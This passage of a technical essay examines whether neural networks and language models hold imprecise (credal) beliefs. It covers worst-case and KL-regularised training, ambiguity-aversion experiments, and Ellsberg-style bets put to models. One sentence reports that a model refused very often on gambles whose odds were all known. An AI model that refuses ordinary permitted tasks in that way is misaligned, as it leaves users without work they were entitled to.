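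In many ordinary problems, a set of priors does converge towards a single precise belief. Caprio and colleagues illustrate this with three bell-curve priors for an unknown average whose true value is 0. The priors have means of 2, 3 and −2 and variances of 1, 2 and 2. With repeated updating, the change from one round to the next quickly approaches zero. The means of the second and third priors start 5 apart. If each observation has a variance of 1, as in their example, the updated means are about 0.24 apart after 10 observations and about 0.025 apart after 100.

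Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that their results for fixed evidence are of limited interest because real evidence changes from one update to the next. They suggest a pessimistic version that gives each event the lowest updated probability any allowed evidence would produce. To make the result a probability distribution, they assume that the same evidence gives the lowest probability for every event. But evidence that lowers the probability of an event raises the probability of its opposite, so the assumption can hold only if all the allowed evidence leads to the same updated belief.

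In their last result, Caprio and colleagues allow the evidence to vary. They show that the final set lies between an inner and an outer limit if the updates satisfy further conditions and the sequence of sets converges. They say that researchers have to check convergence case by case.

With Gelb's doubling coin, the sets don't settle. Suppose a credal set contains the prior behind Laplace's rule and another prior equivalent to adding nine heads to the data. After a million tosses, their forecasts differ by less than 0.00001, but both keep rising and falling with the runs. The set has become almost precise, but its forecasts are still wrong. Being imprecise about the weights of hypotheses doesn't help if all the hypotheses are false.

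## Can worst-case or reward training produce imprecise beliefs?

Training on a fixed mixture of tasks leads to precise forecasts because the mixture gives each task a definite frequency. A designer who doesn't want to rely on those frequencies can choose a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions over the data and train the network on its worst expected loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

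Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss. This method is called distributionally robust optimisation. A network can do perfectly well on this objective without representing any credal set, even though the method seems a natural way to give it one because it applies the maximin rule to losses.

### Training against an adversary

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the method to groups within a dataset. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a network could do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The researchers sorted the photographs into four groups by bird and background, and $\mathcal Q$ contained every weighted mixture of the groups, which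 makes it a credal set with a corner for each group. The highest expected loss occurs at a corner, so the objective reduces to the loss on the worst group.

This kind of training alternates between updating an adversary and updating a learner. The adversary is only a list of group weights, and each update shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss. The learner then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

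Suppose 90% of the training sequences come from the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the rest come from the 0.3 coin, and a network has to forecast the first toss. Ordinary training on log loss gives a forecast of 0.66, with an expected loss of 0.61 on the 0.7 coin and 0.88 on the 0.3 coin. An adversary would shift weight to the 0.3 coin, and the learner would lower its forecast until it reached 0.5, where the loss is 0.69 on both coins. Any other forecast has a higher loss on one of the coins. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes equal losses across groups as the ideal result when the groups have equally noisy labels.

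A network that always outputs 0.5 meets this objective exactly, without needing to store 0.3, 0.7 or the range between them. The minimax theorem implies that ordinary training on equal numbers of the two coins would have produced the same forecast. The set is part of the training objective, and the adversary, not the network, searches it.

Worst-case training can also make no difference. The table gives the accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured on the worst group of new examples. Besides the birds, they used photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour, and pairs of sentences, labelled as agreeing, conflicting or neither.

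| Task | Training | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| hair colour | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| sentence pairs | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| birds | stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| hair colour | stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| sentence pairs | stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. Both the average loss and the worst loss were then close to zero, so a network that did well on one objective did well on the other. The bird photographs still showed some benefit, but the method helped on all three tasks only when the researchers stopped training before the network could fit everything. A strong penalty on large weights also worked for the two sets of photographs. (Forecasts for the 0.3 and 0.7 coins can never reach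 zero loss, so the two objectives can still favour different forecasts there.)

Proofs that these alternating steps find the robust solution cover only simple cases. Sagawa and colleagues' proof assumes convex losses, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best worst-case objective for a single neuron.

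Adversarial training applies the same alternation to inputs. The adversary changes each input slightly to raise the loss, and the network trains on the changed inputs. According to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), this is among the most effective defences in supervised learning, and researchers have extended it to agents that learn from rewards.

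In robust reinforcement learning, the adversary usually acts on the agent's surroundings. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models simulator errors as extra forces on the agent's body, and trains an adversary in a zero-sum game to apply the forces that most reduce the agent's reward. In a driving task in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), the agent and the adversary each control a car. They take turns making policy-gradient updates, with the adversary taking either one or three steps for each of the agent's. An agent may overfit to its current opponent. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a remedy in which the adversary sometimes plays an average of its past strategies.

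As with the coins, none of this requires the agent to represent the set of possible disturbances. The agent experiences one stream of disturbances and learns to earn reward there. If the adversary settles on a stable mix, the agent's best policy is that of a Bayesian who expects that mix. Aryal and colleagues also point out that robust methods usually assume a fixed environment that has some unknown parameters and doesn't depend on the agent's policy, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of a-measures and updates them, including their offsets.

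### An objective of infra-Bayesian form

There is one case in which ordinary gradient training, with no separate adversary, optimises an objective with the same mathematical form as an infradistribution. Let $p$ be a single distribution over outcomes, $f$ the payoff and $\beta>0$ a number called the tilt. The exponentially tilted payoff is

$$T_\beta(f)=-\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-\beta f}\big].$$

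The exponential gives low payoffs extra influence. For a fair bet that pays 0 or 1, the tilted payoff is close to the average of 0.5 when the tilt is tiny. It falls to 0.283 when the tilt is 2 and to 0.069 when the tilt is 10.

The link to worst cases uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(q\|p)=\sum_\omega q(\omega)\ln\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}$, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. Let $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{-\beta f}]$, and define a pessimistic distribution

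$$q^*(\omega)=\frac{p(\omega)e^{-\beta f(\omega)}}{Z}.$$

Writing out $D(q\|q^*)$ and rearranging gives, for every distribution $q$,

$$\mathbb E_q[f]+\frac1\beta D(q\|p)=-\frac1\beta\ln Z+\frac1\beta D(q\|q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$. The left side is therefore lowest at $q^*$, which means that

$$T_\beta(f)=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb E_q[f]+\frac1\beta D(q\|p)\Big\}.$$

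Each $q$ defines an a-measure with a scale of 1 and an offset of $D(q\|p)/\beta$, which doesn't depend on the bet. The a-measure's value for a bet is the expected payoff under $q$ plus the offset, and the tilted payoff is the lowest of these values over all $q$. A bet that always pays 0 has value 0 and one that always pays 1 has value 1, as the definition of an infradistribution requires. The table shows the calculation for the fair bet with a tilt of 2.

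| Chance of winning under $q$ | Expected payoff | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.041 | 0.341 |
| 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

The worst case is a 0.119 chance of winning. A zero chance would give a lower expected payoff, but it is so far from a fair bet that its larger offset makes the expected payoff plus offset higher.

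The offset also distinguishes this objective from a credal set. Doubling every payoff doubles a credal set's lower expectation, but the tilted payoff rises only from 0.283 to 0.338 when the prize doubles from 1 to 2. A designer who wants a true credal set can drop the penalty and allow only distributions within a fixed divergence of $p$. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) shows that the worst distribution in such a set has the same exponential form, with a tilt that depends on the size of the set. If the divergence limit is 0.328, for example, the worst chance of winning is again 0.119, so the bet is worth 0.119 for a prize of 1 and 0.238 for a prize of 2.

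Gradient descent can optimise the tilted objective directly. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) gives the version for losses, which reduces a contest between a learner and a penalised adversary to a single function to minimise. The function's gradient is a weighted average of the gradients on individual examples, and each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss. A common shortcut calculates these weights within each small batch. In a batch of one, the only example gets all the weight, so the shortcut is the same as ordinary average-loss training.

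*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies such weights to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Its algorithm gives extra weight to the stretches of text with the highest losses, and chooses how strongly to favour them to fit a set of fixed size. The set consists of different ways to weight the training text, so a model could do well on the objective without being imprecise about any question of fact.

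### Tilting only what is unknown

An agent trained on the tilted payoff need not have an imprecise belief, because an agent with a precise belief can have the same objective. Maximising $T_\beta(f)$ is equivalent to maximising the expected value of $-e^{-\beta f}$ under $p$ alone, as a risk-averse agent with a single distribution would. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) notes that control theorists have shown a similar equivalence between robust control and control with an exponential cost.

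The fair-coin control from the ticket test shows this. An agent with a tilt of 2 values a ticket at 0.283 even when it knows the coin is fair. An imprecise agent would value that ticket at 0.5.

A designer could get a closer match by applying the tilt only across coins. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be the 0.3 coin or the 0.7 coin. A ticket on heads has an average payoff of 0.3 with one and 0.7 with the other. Tilting those two averages by 2 gives

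$$-\tfrac12\ln\frac{e^{-0.6}+e^{-1.4}}2\approx0.461.$$

A ticket on tails has the same value, so the two add up to 0.92, while a ticket on a known fair coin is worth 0.5. With a tilt of 20, each ticket on the unknown coin is worth 0.335, close to the lower expectation of 0.3. An agent that valued bets this way would prefer known odds to unknown ones on both sides of the same event, as in Ellsberg's urn. It would still have an ordinary second-order distribution over the coins, but it wouldn't value a bet by its average under that distribution.

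The designer would train for this by averaging the payoffs for each coin before applying the tilt. But if the bets never varied, the network could again succeed by acting on a single pessimistic distribution.

### Penalties that protect against changed rewards

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty of another kind. It keeps the agent's policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, so that the agent maximises

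$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\frac1\beta D(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty to stop a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that it makes the agent robust to changes in its rewards. For any policy, the penalised objective equals the worst expected reward after an adversary subtracts an amount $\Delta r(a)$ from the reward for each action $a$, subject to the limit

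$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta r(a)}\le1.$$

Because of the limit, the adversary can't lower the reward for one action without raising the reward for another.

In one of their examples, two actions pay 1.1 and 0.8, the reference policy picks each half the time, and $\beta=1$. The best penalised policy takes the better action 57% of the time. The adversary's worst change to the rewards subtracts 0.139 from the better action and adds 0.161 to the other, so that both pay 0.961. An agent that always took the better action would guarantee itself only 0.407, because the adversary could cut that action's reward by 0.693 and offset the cut by raising the reward of the action the agent never took. A higher $\beta$ weakens both the penalty and the adversary. At $\beta=10$ the agent takes the better action 95% of the time.

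Brekelmans and colleagues also trained an agent on a grid where it earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the goal, the adversary's worst change lowered the reward for moving towards the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protected the agent against larger changes but lowered the value of its objective.

This is a true maximin result about a very common form of training, but the set contains reward functions, and an agent can be unsure about its rewards while being certain how the world works. Uncertainty about the world also links the payoffs of different bets. If 10 of the black balls in Ellsberg's urn were yellow instead, the expected payoff of a bet on black would fall by 1/9 of the prize, and the expected payoff of a bet on red or yellow would rise by the same amount. An adversary that changes rewards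 can lower one payoff without raising the other. Brekelmans and colleagues mention related work in which a different penalty, on the agent's estimates of future value, gives robustness to changes in the environment.

In the ticket test, a KL penalty makes a precise agent's choices look noisy. Suppose the agent gives event E a probability of 0.4 and the reference policy buys each ticket half the time. The agent then buys the ticket on E more than half the time at any price below 0.4, and does the same for the ticket on not-E at any price below 0.6. These two limits sum to 1, as they should for a precise belief.

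But the reference policy can make this test misleading. If it buys only 20% of the time and $\beta$ is about 6.9, both limits fall by 0.2, to 0.2 and 0.4, which are the limits of an agent whose probability for E ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. A language model that tended to decline bets before training could therefore look imprecise afterwards. Bets on a fair coin would again reveal the cause, because the agent would pay only 0.3 for them.

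### Agents trained to notice what they don't know

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues designed two forms of meta-training in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, one to make agents sensitive to risk and the other to make them sensitive to ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown.

For risk, the researchers had the program draw several possible next outcomes and select one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the agent's current estimate of that outcome's value. If $\beta$ is negative, the agent gets low-value outcomes more often than the true odds imply. They tested this on a choice between an urn with a certain payoff and one with a random payoff. With $\beta=-1$, the agents chose the certain urn most of the time, and with $\beta=0$ they were nearly neutral.

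In effect, this environment draws outcomes from the pessimistic distribution $q^*$. With $\beta=-2$, an agent would win a fair bet 11.9% of the time and, after enough draws, learn to value it at 0.119. The bet's tilted payoff is higher, at 0.283, because it includes an offset of 0.164 that the agent never receives. For weak tilts, leaving out the offset doubles the agent's aversion to variance.

The method for ambiguity had two stages. The researchers first trained an ensemble of 20 agents on urns of ten marbles, in which green marbles gave a reward of 1, white 0 and red −1. They then trained another network to choose between urns using only the average and the spread of the 20 agents' values for each choice, so that it would respond to their disagreement and not to the particular urn. This second stage also included blue marbles, which the agents disagreed about because they had not been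 trained on them. The reward for a blue marble was −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the run.

The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to every agent. The agent chose between an urn of ten white marbles, worth exactly 0, and an urn with some mix of green, red and yellow. For each setting, the researchers trained five agents and tested them on all 66 possible mixes, with the marbles listed in 100 different orders.

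The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles. As it grew, agents that had received a reward of −1 for blue avoided the mixed urn more, and agents that had received 1 or 2 for blue chose it more. The results were similar over 20 rounds in which the agents saw only the marbles they drew.

In a larger test, agents had to walk around a room containing 20 marbles. Agents trained with blue marbles that lowered their reward picked up fewer marbles of a new grey kind than agents trained with blue marbles that raised it. The agents that picked up fewer grey marbles also collected slightly fewer green ones, partly because they had to steer around the grey ones.

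These experiments are the closest anyone in this literature has come to training an attitude to ambiguity into a network, and they show that a network can learn this attitude from experience. They are weaker evidence of an imprecise belief. The designers built the set by keeping 20 agents separate, and they trained the network that made the choices to maximise its average reward. That network may have learned only that marbles tend to give a reward of −1 when the agents disagree. An agent with a precise expectation that yellow marbles are bad would make the same choices.

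The researchers describe a control from Ellsberg that would help, in which an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two colours in the unknown urn and checks whether the agent still avoids that urn. None of their five experiments included such a swap. In their setting, it would require one bet that pays if yellow marbles turn out to be good and another that pays if they turn out to be bad. An agent that expected yellow marbles to be bad would take the second bet, whereas an agent that avoided disagreement itself would refuse both.

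### Would training select for caution?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism object more generally that if training contains few adversaries, it should favour an ordinary Bayesian over a maximin agent. The maximin agent gives up reward whenever the world is not hostile, as Aryal and colleagues' agent did in mostly safe worlds, so it would earn less than the Bayesian during such training.

Omega's bets show how strong this pressure is. With the payoffs given earlier, betting earns more on average than declining when Omega is hostile in fewer than about 9.5% of training rounds. Each gradient step on average reward then makes the network more likely to bet. If Omega is hostile more often, the network learns to decline, but so would a Bayesian who knew that frequency. If the input contained a clue to which rounds were hostile, the network would learn to bet in some rounds and decline in others, again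 like a Bayesian.

By definition, no policy has a higher average reward on the training distribution than the Bayes-optimal policy. An imprecise agent can at best match that reward, no matter how many adversaries training includes.

One critic of the theory replies on Kosoy's behalf that no agent can really be an ordinary Bayesian, because none has hypotheses that describe the whole world. A real agent might come closer to using infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which require less detail. But the critic doubts that this is enough to defend the theory. To perform well, an infra-Bayesian agent would probably also need hypotheses too detailed to be feasible, and its pessimism would still be unnecessary in most situations. On this view, no real system could fully adopt either theory, and little beyond the basic idea of updating on evidence would help explain how such a system thinks.

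Training on average reward favours the policy with the highest average among those a limited network can carry out. The reply is right that a network can't compute the Bayes-optimal policy for a complicated world, but this doesn't imply that training would favour maximin. Gradient descent selects policies by the reward they earn in training, whether or not the network could have described the environment that produced the reward. The favoured policy might be cautious if a rule such as "never bet against a good predictor" takes less capacity than a model of the predictor, but only because caution earns more reward on average.

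The reply is stronger once training ends. If the network meets situations unlike those in its training, the training frequencies no longer determine which policy is best, and we can't predict the network's behaviour from the selection argument. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that ambiguity arises when an agent's hypotheses leave out some of the mechanisms at work, which is close to Kosoy's concern. Their agents' behaviour with yellow marbles depended on what had happened with blue ones. Whether a network is cautious in a new situation may therefore depend on whether unfamiliar things went badly in training.

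### Training that would reward imprecision

Worst-case training can produce choices that fit no single distribution only if the adversary moves after the bet is known. Suppose an event E has a chance between 0.2 and 0.6, and a network is offered a ticket on E in some episodes and on not-E in others, at random prices. If the adversary must fix the chance before the ticket is drawn, the network does best by buying either ticket only at prices up to 0.5, as a precise agent could. If the adversary sees the ticket first, it sets the chance of E to 0.2 when the ticket is on E and 0.6 when the ticket is on not-E. The best price limits are then 0.2 for E and 0.4 for not-E, which no single probability of E would produce.

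A suitable training environment would therefore show the network its payoffs, vary them between episodes and take the worst case separately for each. It should also include many bets with known odds that the adversary can't affect, because otherwise the network could learn to underpay for every bet.

Varying the payoffs more widely would favour representing the set. A network could memorise a separate answer for every pair of payoffs on E and not-E, but it would need far less capacity to store 0.2 and 0.6 and calculate each bet's worst case from them. If the range changed from one episode to the next, the network would have to compute both ends from its input. This seems the most promising way to get gradient descent to build a credal set in a network's activations, but the argument assumes that gradient descent favours solutions that need less capacity, and it needs an experiment to confirm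 it.

Even in this environment, precise beliefs could explain the network's behavior. During training, E happens less often when the network holds a ticket on E, so the network could become the suspicious agent from the ticket test, with a precise belief that the odds depend on the offer. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to tell the network after training that someone fixed the chance of E in advance and chose the ticket alphabetically. A suspicious network should then return to a single probability, while an imprecise one should keep its limits of 0.2 and 0.4.

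Rewarding the infra-Bayesian update takes a different order of moves. In the urn with a prize of $k$ for yellow, the adversary would choose the number of black balls after seeing $k$ but before the draw. Let $b$ be the resulting chance of black, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the network bets on black after hearing "not yellow". The expected payoff of the whole episode is

$$\frac{1-\pi}3+\pi b+k\Big(\frac23-b\Big).$$

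Its slope is $b-\frac13$ with respect to $\pi$ and $\pi-k$ with respect to $b$. Both slopes are zero only when $b=\frac13$ and $\pi=k$, so the balance point is the infra-Bayesian policy of betting on black with probability $k$. A precise agent that believed $b=\frac13$ would be indifferent between red and black, so only the adversary's responses keep the network near $k$.

However, simple gradient steps don't settle at that point. Suppose $k=0.6$ and the two players start at $\pi=0.5$ and $b=\frac13$. The adversary raises $b$ because the network bets on black too rarely, and the network responds by betting on black more often. Once $\pi$ passes 0.6, the adversary starts to lower $b$, and eventually the network reverses too. If both take small steps of equal size, $\pi$ keeps moving between about 0.5 and 0.7. Its average over a full cycle is the infra-Bayesian answer of 0.6, but stopping training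 at an arbitrary moment could give any value in that range.

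## Do today's language models behave as if their beliefs were imprecise?

Language models usually prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, as an agent with imprecise beliefs would. But a model with a precise belief could make the same choices if it broke ties in favour of known odds, and so could a model that was repeating a familiar answer from its training data. The published experiments don't rule out either explanation.

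Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. The model chose an urn for a bet that paid $20 on red, then for one that paid $20 on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and all 400 answers followed the usual human pattern of choosing the known urn for both colours.

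Offering bets on both colours was a good choice, because it rules out a model that assigns red a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn. Such a model should have chosen that urn for the bet on black. The only precise belief that fits both choices is a probability of exactly 1/2, which is also the most natural precise belief about an urn like this. It makes the two urns equally good, but the prompt didn't include indifference as an option. A model that always broke ties in favour of the known urn would have given the same 400 answers.

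Some newer models seem to break ties towards the safer option. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated that the full-size GPT-5.6 valued the gamble at 9.49 tokens, which they count as perfect risk neutrality. Since the sure amounts were whole numbers, the model apparently preferred the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10, the gamble's expected value.

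A slightly larger prize on the unknown urn would break the tie. If that urn paid 21 dollars and the known urn still paid 20, a model with a precise belief of 1/2 should switch, because its expected winnings would be 10.50 dollars instead of 10. A maximin chooser who thought the chance of either colour was between 0.4 and 0.6 would switch only if the unknown urn paid more than 25 dollars.

The two bets should also be in separate conversations. Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt, though they told the model to treat them separately. As with the two tickets, a maximin agent that planned for both bets together could offset one against the other, so it would have no reason to avoid the unknown urn.

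### Smaller models and other urns

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. In one version, the known urn held 25 red balls and 25 black balls, the other held 50 red and black balls in unspecified proportion, and drawing a red ball from either paid 30 dollars. The researchers varied the prize and the wording and randomized the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, much more often than people typically do.

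The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B seemed to have no preference between the urns, but randomising their order showed that it was mostly choosing by position. Without the randomisation, it could have looked strongly averse to unknown odds or strongly attracted to them.

When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it switched between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds almost exactly where their expected values crossed. A general dislike of gambling therefore can't explain why it avoided the unknown urn. But the urn bets paid only on red, so a precise belief that red was slightly less likely than black in that urn would be enough to explain the choice. The two urns always offered the same prize, so a habit of breaking ties in favor of the known urn would explain it too.

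*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) used a wider range of bets. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two, three or four gambles at a time from a pool of 30, with payoffs between 0 and 3 dollars. According to *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, which describes the GPT-4o experiment, eight of the gambles gave full ball counts and the rest left some of the contents unknown. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, and Helzner measured how closely its choices followed expected utility. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity to expected utility fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude's results showed no clear trend.

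Helzner found no sign that the expected-utility model fitted the choices badly, but this is weak evidence against imprecise beliefs, because his model could give each gamble its own probabilities without requiring those for different gambles to agree. It could fit aversion to a bet on black by making black unlikely, and aversion to a bet on yellow by making yellow unlikely, even if both bets used the same urn. Helzner says this model has the wrong form to test for ambiguity aversion. The language models also chose between written assessments they had produced earlier, so the results reflect the quality of those assessments as well as the final choice.

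### Could the models be repeating textbook answers?

Bini and colleagues' prompt is worded much like the problem in textbooks, where readers learn that most people choose the known urn. A language model could learn to give that answer without forming any belief about the urn.

Two of their other results make this explanation more plausible. They compared newer large models with older ones on six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's, and ten about beliefs, such as whether a model ignores sample size. The newer models were 27 percentage points more likely to give the typical human answer on preferences, but 41 points more likely to give the rational answer on beliefs. A model would learn both patterns from textbooks, which usually report what people choose in preference problems and explain the correct answer in belief problems. Bini and colleagues suggest that the first pattern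 could instead arise because developers train newer models more heavily on human feedback.

The researchers also tried to make the models more rational by telling them to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 points. Adding a summary of the biases that psychologists have found in people lowered the share of rational answers on three questions about risk by 29 points, compared with the investor instruction alone. The summary apparently led the models to show those biases, even though they had been told to be rational. The three questions didn't include Ellsberg's urns, so the effect there could be different.

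Altering the problems could show whether a model's choices come from a habit learned from textbooks or from a belief about the urn. The table shows what three agents would do if each bet were offered in a separate conversation. Before receiving any extra information, the precise agent gives red a probability of 1/2, and the maximin agent gives it a range from 0.4 to 0.6. The third agent always chooses the urn with known contents.

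| Bet | Precise agent | Maximin agent | Textbook habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| on either colour, both urns pay 20 | either urn | known urn | known urn |
| on either colour, unknown urn pays 21 | unknown urn | known urn | known urn |
| on red, both pay 20, unknown urn has at least 60 red balls in 100 | unknown urn | unknown urn | known urn |

The second bet distinguishes the precise agent from the maximin agent, and the third reveals the habit. None of the urn experiments described here reports either change.

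Another option is to ask about something that can't be in the training data. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) builds a set of questions with no objective probabilities. One is about a fictional scientific instrument, with four real kinds of measurement as possible answers. A similar question about an invented device could replace the urn in Ellsberg's problem, though a capable model might still recognise the problem's structure.

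Researchers should also check how the answers change with wording. Mikaelson and colleagues did this thoroughly for known odds, with 68 rewordings of the same gamble. Leaving aside the most divergent fifth, the value placed on the gamble moved by less than 0.01 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by about 0.9 for Claude Opus 5. These figures are spreads, so Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues call it the most stable at one point in their discussion. The other three models were probably calculating the expected value each time. They would be good subjects for the 21-dollar bet, because a model that reliably calculates expected values should switch urns if it gives each colour a probability of 1/2.

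### Ranges that models state

Researchers can also ask a model for a range of probabilities. They usually test such answers for calibration, but a well-calibrated range doesn't imply an imprecise belief. Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for the lengths of 100 rivers, and 90 of the ranges contain the true length. The ends of each range could be the 5% and 95% points of a single probability distribution.

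A range for the probability of one event is harder to check, because the event either happens or doesn't. If a model outputs "20% to 40%" for each of 1,000 events and 300 happen, its answers are right on average, but "exactly 30%" or "0% to 100%" would have been right too.

A model's ranges should widen when it has less evidence, but this would not show imprecision either, because the ranges of a Bayesian with precise beliefs would also widen. A Bayesian who considers every bias of a coin equally likely at first would give a 95% range of about 0.39 to 0.89 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and about 0.67 to 0.73 after 700 heads in 1,000. This Bayesian has a second-order distribution over the coin's bias and would still bet according to that distribution's average.

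*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates and upper bounds from 241 models for a risk whose true size nobody knows. The average estimate was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% gave between 0% and 70%. Many of the models may have learned the same figure from similar text, so their agreement doesn't mean that any one of them had a precise belief. When the models reasoned before answering, their stated uncertainty widened towards higher risk. Reasoning added no outside evidence, though it may have brought up considerations that a quick answer missed, so the width of a stated range depends partly on how the model produces its answer.

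Asking about an event and its negation gives a slightly better test. If a model gives an event a probability of 30% and its negation 50%, no single probability fits both answers. The model might be reporting the lower ends of its ranges, or it might be inconsistent. A researcher could check by asking for the upper ends, which should be 50% for the event and 70% for its negation if the model is reporting ranges.

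A model's stated probabilities are better evidence of its beliefs if they also predict what it does. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of succeeding at tasks and let them accept or decline contracts for the work. Allowing for some risk aversion, their decisions were roughly rational given the single probabilities they had stated, so precise beliefs could account for most of this behaviour. A similar test for stated ranges would check whether the most a model would pay for each of the two tickets equals the lower end of the range it states for that outcome. If those two prices summed to 1, the model would be betting as if it held a single probability, even if it had stated a range.

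An existing method covers half of that test. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), the model chose between a stated percentage chance of winning 100 dollars and a chance described only by a phrase. Varying the percentage shows which number the model treats as equal to the phrase. A researcher would also need to offer a bet that pays if the described event doesn't happen. If the model treated the bet on the event as equal to a 55% chance and the bet against it as equal to a 25% chance, the total would be 80%, and the shortfall from 100% would suggest a range of probabilities. But the paper found that verbal descriptions made choices unstable, so the shortfall would have to be larger than the variation between phrasings to count as evidence.

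Nobody appears to have run the full two-ticket test on a language model.

### Why "I don't know" is weak evidence

A model that declines to answer may seem to have no definite belief, but a precise forecaster also declines when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one loses $c$ and "I don't know" scores 0. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of $p-(1-p)c$, so it is worthwhile only if

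$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, a precise forecaster answers whenever its probability of being right is above 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if a wrong answer loses 3 points, and to 0.9 if it loses 9. If a wrong answer loses nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right beats "I don't know". Many tests score wrong and blank answers equally, so training a model to do well on them would teach it to guess, while training with a large penalty for mistakes would teach the same model to abstain. The number of abstentions would therefore depend on the grading as well as on the model's beliefs.

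Some models also refuse for reasons unrelated to the odds. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often in their gambles. Imprecise beliefs can't explain those refusals, because every probability was known.

*Free Energy Heuristics* gives more weight to abstention. The paper put candidate questions to four models and treated a question as an especially strong example of Knightian uncertainty if all four answered "cannot be determined" or something equivalent. That may be a reasonable way to select questions, but it reveals little about the models' beliefs. A forecaster with precise beliefs could give each of four answers a probability of 25% and still choose "cannot be determined" because it expected a grader to mark that as correct. The paper did redesign one question so that withholding an answer had an unknown downside of its own, which makes abstaining less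 obviously safe.

Abstention on a yes-or-no question is more informative when the penalty for a mistake is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a mistake scores −0.9 and abstaining scores 0. As with Omega's bet, a precise forecaster always expects to gain from at least one of the two answers, so it should never abstain. A maximin agent whose probability for yes runs from 0.4 to 0.7 has a worst-case expected score of −0.14 for yes and −0.33 for no, so it abstains. The researcher should set the temperature to zero, so that the agent can't privately randomize between answers, and should include questions with known odds to identify models that abstain by default.

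Engineers can also make a system abstain based on a real credal set. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains several small add-ons to one frozen language model and uses their forecasts to calculate a lower and an upper probability for each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every other answer. For example, it would commit to an answer with a range of 0.45 to 0.55 if no other answer's upper probability exceeded 0.4, while a precise forecaster facing a penalty of 3 would abstain. But the set comes from the collection of add-ons, so the system's abstentions don't show that the original model had imprecise beliefs.

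### Looking for missing knowledge in the activations

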